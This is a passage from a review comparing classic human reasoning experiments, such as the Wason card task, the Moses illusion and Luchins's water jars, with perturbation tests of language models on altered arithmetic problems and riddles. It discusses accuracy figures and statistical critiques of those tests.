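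An under-age drinker is easy to picture and worth looking for. Someone eating haddock without gin is also easy to picture, but there is no reason to look for one. Results with negative rules fit the theory too, because "if there is an A, there is not a 2" comes close to naming the forbidden pair. The theory also covers cases that the other theories leave out. Valiña and Martín list a 1995 experiment with a rule about invented things, "if there are Xow, then there must be a force field". Context helped participants if it suggested counterexamples, even though they had no memories of Xow and the rule didn't involve permission or cheating.

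*On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* accepts that Sperber and his colleagues produced large effects by making counterexamples relevant and easy to think of, but objects that relevance is hard to turn into an exact procedure. Without one, researchers can be tempted to decide that a counterexample was relevant only after seeing that people had noticed it.

### Whether the common answer is a mistake

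All of these theories treat A and 7 as the right answer to the abstract problem and try to explain why people miss it. Oaksford and Chater questioned whether it is the right answer. Suppose someone wants to know whether eating tripe makes people sick, and can question one person who has eaten it, one who hasn't, one who feels sick and one who feels well. It seems sensible to ask the sick person what they ate, although this corresponds to turning over the 2.

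Their model compares the hypothesis that P always brings Q with the hypothesis that P and Q are unrelated. Uncertainty about which is right is −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h), summed over the two hypotheses, and equals one bit when both are equally likely. The expected information gain from a card is the uncertainty before turning it minus the average uncertainty remaining after seeing the other side.

Say that one person in ten eats tripe, and that one in ten people feel sick for other reasons. If tripe always causes sickness, then among 100 people all ten tripe eaters are sick, and so are nine of the other 90, so 10 of the 19 sick people (53%) ate tripe. If there is no connection, only 10% of them did. The same sums for all four people give these results:

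| Person questioned | What the answer may reveal | Chance if tripe causes sickness | Chance if unrelated | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate tripe (P) | Feels sick | 100% | 10% | 0.76 |
| Feels sick (Q) | Ate tripe | 53% | 10% | 0.16 |
| Feels well (not-Q) | Ate tripe | 0% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Avoided tripe (not-P) | Feels sick | 10% | 10% | 0 |

This is the order in which people choose the cards. The order depends on P and Q both being rare, which Oaksford and Chater think is normal for the things people form hypotheses about. Most people who feel well have not eaten tripe whichever hypothesis is right, so asking them whether they have eaten it seldom shows which one is right. If half the population ate tripe, the well person would be the better one to ask, with a gain of 0.31 bits against 0.16 for the sick person.

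So people should choose the not-Q card more often when P is common. Kris Kirby tested this with cards that had a number from 0 to 1,000 on one side and a plus or minus on the other. When the rule was about the number 0, 49% of people chose the not-Q card, compared with 73% when it was about any number from 1 to 1,000. In an older experiment by Johnson-Laird and Wason, people tested "all the triangles are black" by asking to see shapes from a box of 15 black ones and a box of 15 white ones. Everyone eventually asked for all the white shapes, since any of them might have been a triangle, and nobody asked for more than nine black ones. This fits the model, because black was not rare. The result also shows that people can see the value of counterexamples when they can test a rule repeatedly.

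Two findings give good reason to doubt that most people weigh evidence this way. When Masasi Hattori revised the model in 2002, he found that most of his participants ignored the probabilities. People of higher ability are also more likely to choose the P and not-Q cards in the abstract task. This is hard to explain if the more common answer is the better one, though these people may simply take the instructions more literally.

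The instructions usually limit Wason's rule to the four cards on the table, so there is no wider population to learn about, and turning the 2 cannot show that the rule is false. Oaksford and Chater's calculation makes sense for someone who treats the cards as a sample. Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen interviewed people during the task and concluded that some do treat them that way, despite the experimenter's instructions. Others chose only the A, reasoning that if it broke the rule, they would not need to turn another card. A and 7 is still the correct answer to the literal instructions, but a person who answers differently may have reasoned soundly about a slightly different question.

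### Rules about permission and rules about facts

The 2017 and 2018 reviews by Ragni and colleagues cover 228 experiments, grouped by whether they used abstract rules, everyday factual rules or deontic rules (rules about what people may or must do). Many studies reported only the four most common selections in full, so the table gives each selection's share of the total for those four. Leaving out the other answers makes the success rates look higher than they were.

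| Type of rule | Experiments | P only | P and Q | P, Q and not-Q | P and not-Q (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 104 | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday | 44 | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Deontic | 80 | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

Everyday content is associated with a gain of 10 percentage points, and deontic content with a gain of 45. These averages come from different experiments but, like Cosmides's earlier count, they suggest that familiar subject matter has little effect by itself.

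Ragni and colleagues also tested the theories by comparing each experiment with 10,000 simulated ones in which people chose every card independently. Real choices were more predictable because certain cards tend to be chosen together, which counts against theories that treat the cards one at a time. Ragni and colleagues favour a 1970 theory in which people start with the cards that match the rule and some then realise, partly or fully, that they should look for counterexamples. The psychologists Kellen and Klauer argue, in the abstract reproduced in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), that this theory often fails to fit the data and that the field is still far from narrowing down its theories.

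Whatever the right theory is, deontic problems may be easier because the task is different. In the card problem, people have to find out whether the rule is true, whereas in the bar problem they are given the law and have to find out who is breaking it. An under-age drinker breaks the law but doesn't show that there is no such law. As Manktelow and Over wrote, in a sentence quoted by Oaksford and Chater, "A conditional obligation, of course, is not falsified when it is violated."

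Cosmides has the most direct evidence that what people are asked to do with a rule affects which cards they choose. When people had to enforce one of her rules, they mostly chose the P and not-Q cards. When they had to find out whether the rule was in force, with the content unchanged, their choices looked like those in the abstract task. In 2001, Girotto and colleagues similarly kept one sentence about travellers and cholera immunisation and changed the story around it, so that the sentence was a regulation in some versions and a description in others. People's choice of cards depended on the story.

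Enforcing a rule also carries risks that testing a hypothesis does not. In Kirby's version of the drinking problem, with a legal age of 21, 86% of people checked a 19-year-old and 71% checked a four-year-old. When he warned them that they could lose their job for bothering an innocent customer, 81% still checked the 19-year-old but only 39% checked the four-year-old. Either customer would be breaking the law if they were drinking beer, so the logic was identical for both, and people were deciding whether each was worth the trouble of checking.

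Switching from the letter rule to the drinking rule keeps the logical form, but it usually changes the question as well as the subject, and often adds a story and a role to play. A person or model that does well with the drinking rule and badly with the letter rule may be reasoning differently about different content, or may just be better at catching rule-breakers than at testing hypotheses. To tell which, an experimenter has to change only the subject and keep the task the same. When experiments do this, as with the haddock rule, the improvement is usually small or absent.

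## How people do when a familiar problem is changed

A perturbation test starts from something the solver already knows, whereas people in syllogism or card experiments have usually never seen the problems before. The human experiments closest to perturbation tests come from research on memory, habit and school mathematics, where experimenters changed a well-known story, a method people had just practised, or an ordinary kind of sum.

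### The wrong name in a familiar story

In 1981, the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", although in the Bible Noah took the animals. Erickson and Mattson had warned them that some questions might be faulty, and checked that they knew the correct names. A thesis that tabulates the early experiments, *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), lists the rate of such answers as 52% over four questions of this kind.

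When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. One word is different, but the rest of the question still fits a story people know, and they give the answer from that story. In the terms used for models, the question is a changed-answer variant and "two" is a recall error.

The Moses illusion depends on how closely the substituted name resembles the right one. Few people fall for a question about Nixon and the Ark. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, wrote two faulty versions of each of 20 trivia questions. One version used a close substitute (such as Moses for Noah) and the other used a more distant one (such as Goliath). People with unlimited time spotted 30% of the faulty questions when the substitute was close and 47% when it was distant,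 so they missed more than half even of the distant ones.

People are more likely to miss a wrong name when it resembles the right one in sound as well as meaning. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* includes a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. According to Büttner's table, people in one of the paper's experiments answered correctly 91% of the time when the wrong name was unrelated to the right one, 70% when it was close in meaning, and 51% when it was close in both meaning and sound.

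People may miss a wrong name in a question because of partial matching, in which they compare the question with what they remember and stop checking once enough of it fits. This is likelier than the explanation that they notice the mistake and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit tested the politeness explanation in 1991 by asking some people to overlook any wrong names and others to catch them. If people normally noticed a wrong name and then chose to ignore it, catching it should have been no harder than overlooking it. But Büttner reports that people were slower and less accurate when they had to catch it, so politeness can't explain most of the errors.

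### A practised method that hides a shorter one

In Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments, published in 1942, people had to measure out an exact amount of water using three jars of known size and an unlimited supply. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solver can fill the 127-unit jar, then fill the 21-unit jar from it once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

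After several problems that this method could solve, people got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and had to measure out 20. The method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is much quicker. According to 1Cademy, a collection of study notes, everyone who had not practised the long method found the short one, but only 23% of those who had practised it did.

A researcher who marked only these people's answers would have given them a perfect score. The problem is a same-answer variant that also allows a better method. Luchins also included a problem on which the long method fails, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. This problem is the closest in the experiment to a changed-answer variant. The long method leaves 42 units, while filling the first jar and pouring off 3 units gives the right amount. Many people who had practised the long method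 could not solve this problem in the time allowed, although it takes only one subtraction.

The water jar task has an advantage over the Moses question because the experimenter creates the habit and can control its strength. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil gave people different numbers of practice problems, starting from none, and reported that more practice made performance worse. Luchins had noticed no such effect. Macmillan's *Water Jug Problem*, a textbook publisher's summary, adds that the habit can be harder to break when the new problem looks like the old ones.

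### The same puzzle in another story

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon gave people disguised versions of it. In one version, three monsters hold globes and change the globes' sizes. Each monster stands for a disc and each globe size for a peg, so changing a globe from large to small is equivalent to moving a disc from one peg to another. Every legal move in one problem has a counterpart in the other, and such problems are called isomorphs.

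People took about twice as long when the monsters changed the globes' sizes as when they passed the globes to each other. The hardest version took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the ordinary one with discs and pegs. Much of the difficulty seems to come from keeping the rules in mind. Solvers can see that a large disc will not sit on a small one, but they have to memorise which monster may change its globe and when. The gap between easy and hard versions was smaller in a later experiment where people worked on a computer display instead of with pencil and paper.

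Solving one version of a problem doesn't immediately help people with the next, either. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had solved a version about moving things went on to three about changing sizes. The earlier solution didn't help them with the first of these, and a benefit was clear only by the third.

An isomorph is both a same-answer variant, since matching moves solve both versions, and a content swap. The results show that people can be very sensitive to changes that don't affect a problem's structure. But Kotovsky and colleagues measured time, while tests of models usually count right answers. Their isomorphs also changed much more than a name, whereas replacing Oliver with Sophie in a sum about kiwis doesn't give people a new rule to remember.

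### Sums that make no sense

French researchers around 1980 told primary-school children that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. A large majority gave a number, and few questioned whether the problem had an answer. The Colorado Department of Education describes a 2013 repetition with the same result and blames a "compulsion to calculate" that pupils acquire from years of exercises that always have an answer.

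Jiménez and Verschaffel, in *Development of Children's Solutions of Non-Standard Arithmetic Word Problem Solving*, list four beliefs that children pick up from traditional lessons: every word problem has a solution, only one number is correct, finding it always takes a calculation, and the calculation must use all the numbers given. A child who held the last belief would have good reason to subtract the five small kiwis in the *GSM-Symbolic* problem, even if they understood the mathematics.

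The children may also have known that something was wrong. Older students interviewed about similar problems described a conflict between the problem as written and the calculation they felt the teacher expected. The captain problem has no stock answer to recall, so it is closer to tests that give models an impossible premise than to changed-answer variants.

### The bat and the ball without the trick

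A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé, 2013) compared this problem with a control version that gives the price of one item, so that simple subtraction is correct. People who got the original wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control. They seem to have sensed a problem without working out what it was.

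The control version changes the correct answer, but it also makes the problem easier for people because the first answer that comes to mind is now right. A model that has seen the original many times may find the control harder, because "5 cents" is the familiar answer and it may treat plain subtraction as a trap. To test people under the same conditions, an experimenter would have to make sure they knew the trick in the original problem before giving them the version without it.

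In *Do we de-bias ourselves*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people 50 standard and control versions of the bat-and-ball problem in a row, and scores on the standard ones rose only slightly with practice. In one of 59 studies by Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick, the question stated that the answer was $5 and asked people to type the number 5. *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, a blog post about the result, reports that 23% still failed. Some of them had probably stopped reading carefully, so not every wrong human answer should be treated as evidence about reasoning.

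### When people notice the change

Several early experiments on the Moses illusion measured how often people gave the stock answer under different conditions. The figures below come from Büttner's table, and each row is a separate experiment with its own questions.

| What the experimenters did | Stock answers without it | Stock answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Used a less closely related name | 29% | 16% |
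| Stressed the wrong name ("It was Moses who...") | 34% | 9% |
| Told people to put accuracy first | 33% | 18% |
| Had people memorise the relevant facts beforehand | 35% | 31% |

Drawing people's attention to the wrong word helps them far more than reminding them of the right one. That makes sense if people know the right word but fail to check the question against what they know.

General warnings are less reliable. Erickson and Mattson's participants knew that some questions might be faulty and still missed about half of the faulty ones. People catch more errors when errors are common, according to *Memory and the Moses illusion*. In Luchins's water jar experiments, more than half of people found a short solution after he told them "Don't be blind", according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). But in a later paper, quoted by Psychology Software Tools, Luchins described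 most attempts to prevent or weaken the habit as quite ineffective. Giving people real jars and water did not help much either.

Warnings can also make people more suspicious without making them more perceptive, which changes their response bias but not their discriminability. In a 1996 experiment, people who had studied facts with the key name in capitals later caught more wrong names, but they also objected to more sound questions. Ordinary readers tend not to object. In a more recent experiment, 98 students marked 39% of faulty questions and 11% of sound ones as impossible to answer. By the formulas used for syllogisms, their discriminability was about 1 and their criterion about 0.76, so they had some ability to spot a fault but needed a strong impression of one before objecting.

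Extra time helps people only partly. Beucler and colleagues first made people answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then let them reconsider for as long as they liked. Accuracy on faulty questions rose from 20% to 36%, while final accuracy on sound questions was 92%. Most people who had missed the wrong name still missed it after reconsidering, although they had been less sure of their wrong answers from the start. Financial incentives also helped only a little. In two experiments with 613 students in total, the chance to earn up to €12 for correct answers reduced stock answers by 16% in one and by a statistically insignificant 9% in the other.

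A failure that persists when people have extra time may not reflect a lack of ability. Most people in these experiments knew about Noah and could have answered correctly if something had made them look at the name.

Expertise can help people catch a false statement, but a well-learned method or association can also keep them from looking for another. Allison Cantor and Elizabeth Marsh found in 2017 that graduate students in biology and history were less prone to the illusion in their own subject, though not immune. Jennifer Wiley showed in 1998 that people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles that suggested a baseball answer but had a different solution. *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set* similarly suggests that people with a high working-memory capacity may be more likely to stay with the long method in the jar task, because they tend to prefer complex strategies.

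### Tests without a human counterpart

None of these experiments tested people on school arithmetic problems with only the names and numbers changed, as *GSM-Symbolic* tested models. The disguised Tower of Hanoi comes closest, but it gives people new rules to remember as well as a new story. The classic experiments therefore don't test whether a pupil who understands a problem can still solve it when the names change, though such a pupil may well be able to.

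They also don't remove the trick from a problem whose solution people have known for years, as the Monday version of the cowboy riddle does. Luchins's problem with a target of 25 has the right structure, but people had learned the habit it works against only minutes earlier. Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles are a closer match, at least for people who already knew the originals.

Even with identical problems, people and models would have to be tested differently. A researcher can give a model the original and altered versions in separate sessions, with no memory carried over between them. A person who has just answered a question about Noah is more likely to be on guard when the next one mentions Moses, and Beucler and colleagues never showed anyone both versions of a question. Their figures show how much harder the altered questions were for a group, but not which individuals would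 have answered the original correctly.

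## Arithmetic problems with changed names, numbers or added clauses

Most research on same-answer variants has used GSM8K, a collection of about 8,800 school word problems that need only the four basic operations. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of them. But the problems and their solutions are freely available online, so they might have been in a model's training data, and a high score could partly reflect memorization. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates for generating versions with different names and numbers.

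### How a template works

In one template, a cook peels food at a steady rate and then sautés it in batches, and the problem is to find how long she needs for a given total. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that each blank can take. The last two columns of the table fill the blanks to make two versions.

| Blank | Allowed values | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
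| Name | Sophia, Claire, Sarah and others | Sophia | Claire |
| Food | shrimps, onions, clams and others | shrimps | onions |
| Peeled per minute (p) | 4 to 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Size of a batch (b) | 20 to 50, in fives | 30 | 40 |
| Minutes per batch (t) | 5 to 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Total (n) | 60 to 200, in tens | 90 | 160 |

Peeling takes n/p minutes. There are n/b batches, each taking t minutes, so the answer is n/p + (n/b) × t. Sophia needs 15 + 3 × 10 = 45 minutes and Claire needs 20 + 4 × 12 = 68. n must be a multiple of both p and b so that the answer is a whole number.

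Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on them. Every prompt began with eight solved examples and included an instruction to reason step by step.

### The results in 2024

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The extra clauses in the fourth and fifth columns change the calculation, while the clause in the last column should make no difference.

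| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Changing the names and numbers made little difference to GPT-4o's scores, but many smaller models' scores fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. Most of that drop came from changing the numbers. When only the names changed, average scores stayed close to those on the original problems.

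Mirzadeh and colleagues made problems longer by adding clauses. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. With one more clause, the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and the total is $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which lowers the total to $18. Accuracy fell faster and faster as they added clauses, which they took as a sign of pattern matching. But they also note that a clause does not always add exactly one step, and a longer problem gives any solver more chances to make a mistake. Because these problems are harder than the originals, the drop in accuracy can't show whether a model depends on superficial details.

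The biggest drops came from irrelevant clauses, like the one about the five small kiwis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini scored more than 65 points below its GSM8K score. One question listed the current prices of some school supplies and asked how much Liam should pay now, adding that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause didn't generally help, although a few weaker models did much better.

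Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from these results that the models were matching patterns. They also doubted that more training data would help. When they trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, it improved slightly on problems of that kind and got worse on problems with two extra clauses.

### The Alice in Wonderland problem

A second early case, released in May 2024, uses a much shorter problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters each brother has. He has all of Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, so if she has six sisters, he has seven.

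In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers of brothers and sisters in an arithmetic problem and tested each model on each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 solved one version nearly every time and another almost never. GPT-4o averaged 59% correct across four versions, and most other models scored below 40%.

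Chance can't explain such a large swing over 60 attempts at each version. Ambiguity can't easily explain it either, because a model that allowed for half-sisters, for example, should do so whatever the numbers are. The models also had the necessary skills, since they did well on every version when asked how many girls there were in total, which again means adding one to the number of sisters.

A model can also get the right number by accident. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, repeating the number of brothers gives the correct answer. Nezhurina and colleagues read the low-scoring models' solutions and stopped counting answers reached this way as correct.

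Nezhurina and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem was published, solved it almost perfectly but did badly on a related, unpublished problem that featured both Alice and Bob. They suspect that the published problem was in its training data. To see whether this could produce the same pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the published problem. Its score on that problem rose from near zero to near perfect, but it still failed the related one. The experiment shows that memorisation could explain Claude's scores, but not that it does.

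Models trained to reason at length before answering did better, but the accuracy of many still varied widely between versions of the problem. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a version about friends, and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 0.3%, despite scoring 94% on a set of competition problems. o1-preview and o3-mini were more consistent, averaging over 70% across three versions, although Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these models had seen similar problems. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025.

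The Alice problem is better evidence of fragile reasoning than GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, because the swings in accuracy are so large and the controls rule out the simplest explanations. Nezhurina and colleagues say the GSM8K variants gave no conclusive evidence of a breakdown in strong models. But they acknowledge that their own variations lack diversity, so the result may not extend far beyond this family of problems.

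### Chance and larger numbers

A model that solves 80% of school problems in the long run will score between 72 and 88 on about 95% of 100-problem tests. Many of the drops that Mirzadeh and colleagues found were smaller than this eight-point margin. Generating thousands of variants doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the score on the originals still comes from only 100 problems.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* repeated the test with 20 of the 25 models, all open-weight. Its analysis compared the odds of a correct answer on originals and variants, allowing for differences in difficulty between templates. Nineteen models scored lower on the variants, but the drop was statistically significant for only eight. After a correction for running 20 tests, the only significant drop was that of phi-2, a small model whose score fell from 60% to 40%.

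Nearly all the models did worse on the variants, but this could happen without a real effect. They all took the same 100 original problems, and if those happened to be slightly easier, every model would tend to do worse on the variants. The variants did contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range didn't increase significantly. Once the analysis allowed for this, the drop was significant for only four of the eight models.

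Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic errors could not explain much of the drop in scores, because models rarely miscalculated. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its calculations right on the originals and 98.3% on the variants. But small differences add up over several steps. In a problem with four calculations, the chance of getting them all right would be 95.7% on the originals and 93.4% on the variants. That would explain about two points of the model's eight-point drop.

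The re-evaluation also changed how the models had to answer. When phi-2 wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, its drop on the variants disappeared, which suggests that it understood the problems but miscalculated. A two-billion-parameter version of Gemma no longer did worse on the variants when it first listed the quantities in the problem. For two other models, the only explanation found was that they were repeating patterns from their training data, so similar drops can have quite different causes.

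The other models may also have been affected, because a test with only 100 original problems could easily miss a drop of a few points. The results for Phi-3-medium, for instance, are consistent with anything from a large drop to a modest gain.

In 2025, Desi Ivanova and two colleagues analysed Mirzadeh and colleagues' results by treating each answer as a random draw with a fixed chance of success. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant on that assumption, but they think it is the wrong standard for reasoning because someone who understands a problem should solve every version with new names, and someone who doesn't should fail them all. Gemma 2 9B solved some originals but failed versions in which only the names were different.

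This is a reasonable point, because a model's average can stay the same while it gains on some problems and loses on others. But it holds models to a standard that people don't quite meet. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people also sometimes make mistakes on problems they understand, and say only that they believe this variation is extremely small.

### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

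GPT-4o scored 32 points lower on problems with an irrelevant clause, and neither chance nor arithmetic can explain the drop. The clauses might explain it if a sensible reader could think they matter.

A 2026 replication tested the effect of irrelevant clauses on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with such clauses, so the replication used Opus 4.6 to write 945 usable new ones. Accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On those, accuracy fell by at most two points for any model, and the drops were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

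Examples of the clauses give some idea of what the audit did:

| Kept as irrelevant | Removed as ambiguous |
|---|---|
| A discount on orders of 50 or more, when the order is smaller | Three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points, not three |
| Unpaid days off in February, when the question is about a later total | Last month's sale price for the same item |
| Some of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | The weight that the same bags held last season |

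The clause about the baskets plausibly changes the score, so a model that used it was probably reasoning correctly. The other two removed clauses are more debatable. Last month's price doesn't affect what something costs today, and a careful reader would probably ignore it. That clause also closely resembles the one about last year's prices that misled o1-preview. By removing such clauses, the audit may have taken out the hardest fair problems along with the unfair ones. Accuracy would recover whether the removed problems were unfair or just hard.

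The auditors often disagreed about which clauses were ambiguous. Opus 4.6 also audited the problems and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop disappeared with either auditor's selection, which makes the result more convincing, but a sample of 117 is too small to rule out a drop of a few points.

Models also wrote and judged all the clauses. A better test would have people decide which clauses are irrelevant, without knowing how the models performed, and then have other people solve the problems. Until someone does this, the large drops reported in 2024 are weak evidence that models can't reason, because nobody knows how many of them came from a reasonable reading of the question.

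### Graded and searched-for variants

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, from August 2026, used the same 100 original problems and altered them at five levels of severity. It counts a model as having collapsed when its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the originals. Of the four models, only GPT-4o mini collapsed when given irrelevant sentences, which a model had checked for relevance, and it did so at the mildest level. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four, was hardly affected, so a model's weakness alone doesn't explain how easily it is distracted.

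When a problem had an impossible premise, three of the four models detected it only 7% or 8% of the time and usually calculated an answer anyway, much as the French schoolchildren did with the captain's age. None of these models was among the strongest available by August 2026, and the study relied on other models to check many of its problems.

Random variants may also make models look more reliable than they are. Mondorf and colleagues searched for the versions of each problem that were hardest for a given model. They compared the model's written solution to each new version with its solutions to versions it had got right, and treated a larger difference as a sign of difficulty. They changed one blank in the problem at a time and kept the changes that increased the difference. In models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, this search produced performance drops up to five times as large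 as those from random sampling.

The search is useful for finding out whether a model could fail on some version of a task. But it finds a model's worst cases, while Mirzadeh and colleagues measured its average performance. People would also look less reliable if an experimenter searched thousands of versions of a problem for the ones each person was most likely to get wrong.

### People's accuracy and time on altered problems

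In *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency Through Ontology-Guided Interventions*, Hong, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) compared models with people, which none of these tests did, and used a much wider range of changes. They altered five GSM8K problems in 44 ways to make 216 new ones.

Some changes kept the solution method, but others required a quite different one. In one original problem, the solver has to find the profit from the better of two purchases: $5,000 of jewellery that will rise in value by 2.5%, or $8,000 of electronics that will rise by 1.2%. The jewellery earns $125 and the electronics $96, so the answer is $125. In the altered version, the jewellery rises by an unknown x%. It is then the better purchase only if x is above 1.92, so the solver has to give an answer for each case.

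Hong and colleagues sorted the changes by whether the altered problem required more steps or deeper reasoning than the original. The table compares people's performance with the models' average performance.

| Problems | People correct | Models correct | Extra time people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 76% | – |
| Altered, same number of steps | 98.4% | 44.4% | 39% |
| Altered, more steps | 95.2% | 32.0% | 178% |
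| Altered, same depth | 97.7% | 42.1% | 62% |
| Altered, greater depth | 97.3% | 38.4% | 113% |

People stayed accurate by taking longer. Models lost over 30 points even when the number of steps stayed the same, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence that the drop comes mainly from a lack of robustness rather than added difficulty. But people also took 39% longer on those problems, so the problems were probably harder for reasons other than the number of steps.

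Accuracy also depended on the kind of change. GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, answered every problem correctly when only the setting, order or format was different, but 48% of those that contained an ambiguity, a contradiction or an error. The first group is the closest to same-answer variants. There were only five original problems, so these percentages could easily be different for another five.

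The most useful finding for comparing people with models is that the changes hardly affected people's accuracy but slowed them down. The tests of models described here don't measure anything equivalent to people's response time.

### What a fair test would need

A drop in accuracy on variants with the same answer can show that a model's success depended on details that have nothing to do with the solution, but only if the variants are as easy as the originals. Researchers should therefore check the size of the numbers as well as the number of steps. If the variants add information, people should first agree that it is irrelevant.

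The test also has to be large enough to detect a small drop in accuracy. If a model solves about 90% of problems, and the originals and variants are separate sets, each set needs about 870 problems for a drop of three percentage points to reach statistical significance. Comparing each variant with its own original can reduce that number. Asking each version many times, as Nezhurina and colleagues did, shows whether a model fails on it consistently or only occasionally.

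By these standards, the Alice problem provides good evidence that some models from 2024 and 2025 were sensitive to details that should not matter. The evidence from GSM8K is weaker, and the strongest models' scores hardly dropped when only names and numbers changed. But a model could pass every test of this kind by applying a familiar method to new numbers. Only changed-answer variants can test whether it would detect that the method no longer works.

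## Riddles and logic puzzles changed so that the known answer is wrong

A hundred closed lockers stand in a row. One person opens them all, a second closes every second locker, a third changes every third one (opening it if it is closed and closing it if it is open), and so on until a hundred people have walked past. Each locker changes once for every number that divides its position, so it ends up open only if its position has an odd number of divisors. Only square numbers do, and there are ten of them up to 100, so ten lockers end up open.

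In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) ended the 100-locker puzzle after the second person. Every second locker is then closed, leaving 50 open, but Google's Gemini still answered 10. This is almost certainly a recall error, because 10 is the answer to the famous version and is hard to reach by following what the two people do, whereas an answer of 49 or 51 could have been a miscount.

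### Puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, hand-edited 97 well-known puzzles from the internet, changing as few words as possible to make the answer obvious. Four people marked the models' final answers and conferred when one was unclear. They also counted how many solutions to the easy versions were wrong because they nearly copied the solution to the original puzzle.

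| Model | Originals correct | Easy versions correct | Near copies, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 20 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 31 |
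| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 40 |

Every model did worse on the easy versions, by 13 points (o3) to 62 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). The edits were meant to make the puzzles easier, so added difficulty can't explain part of the drop, as it can in *MATH-Perturb*.

### Recall errors and other mistakes

Recall errors are clearest when a model's answer nearly copies the standard one. One example is o1's answer to an edited version of the Linda problem. The original problem asks whether a politically active woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The first is more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The edited version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in that movement. o1 identified the question as a version of the Linda problem, repeated the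 usual explanation and chose the bank teller.

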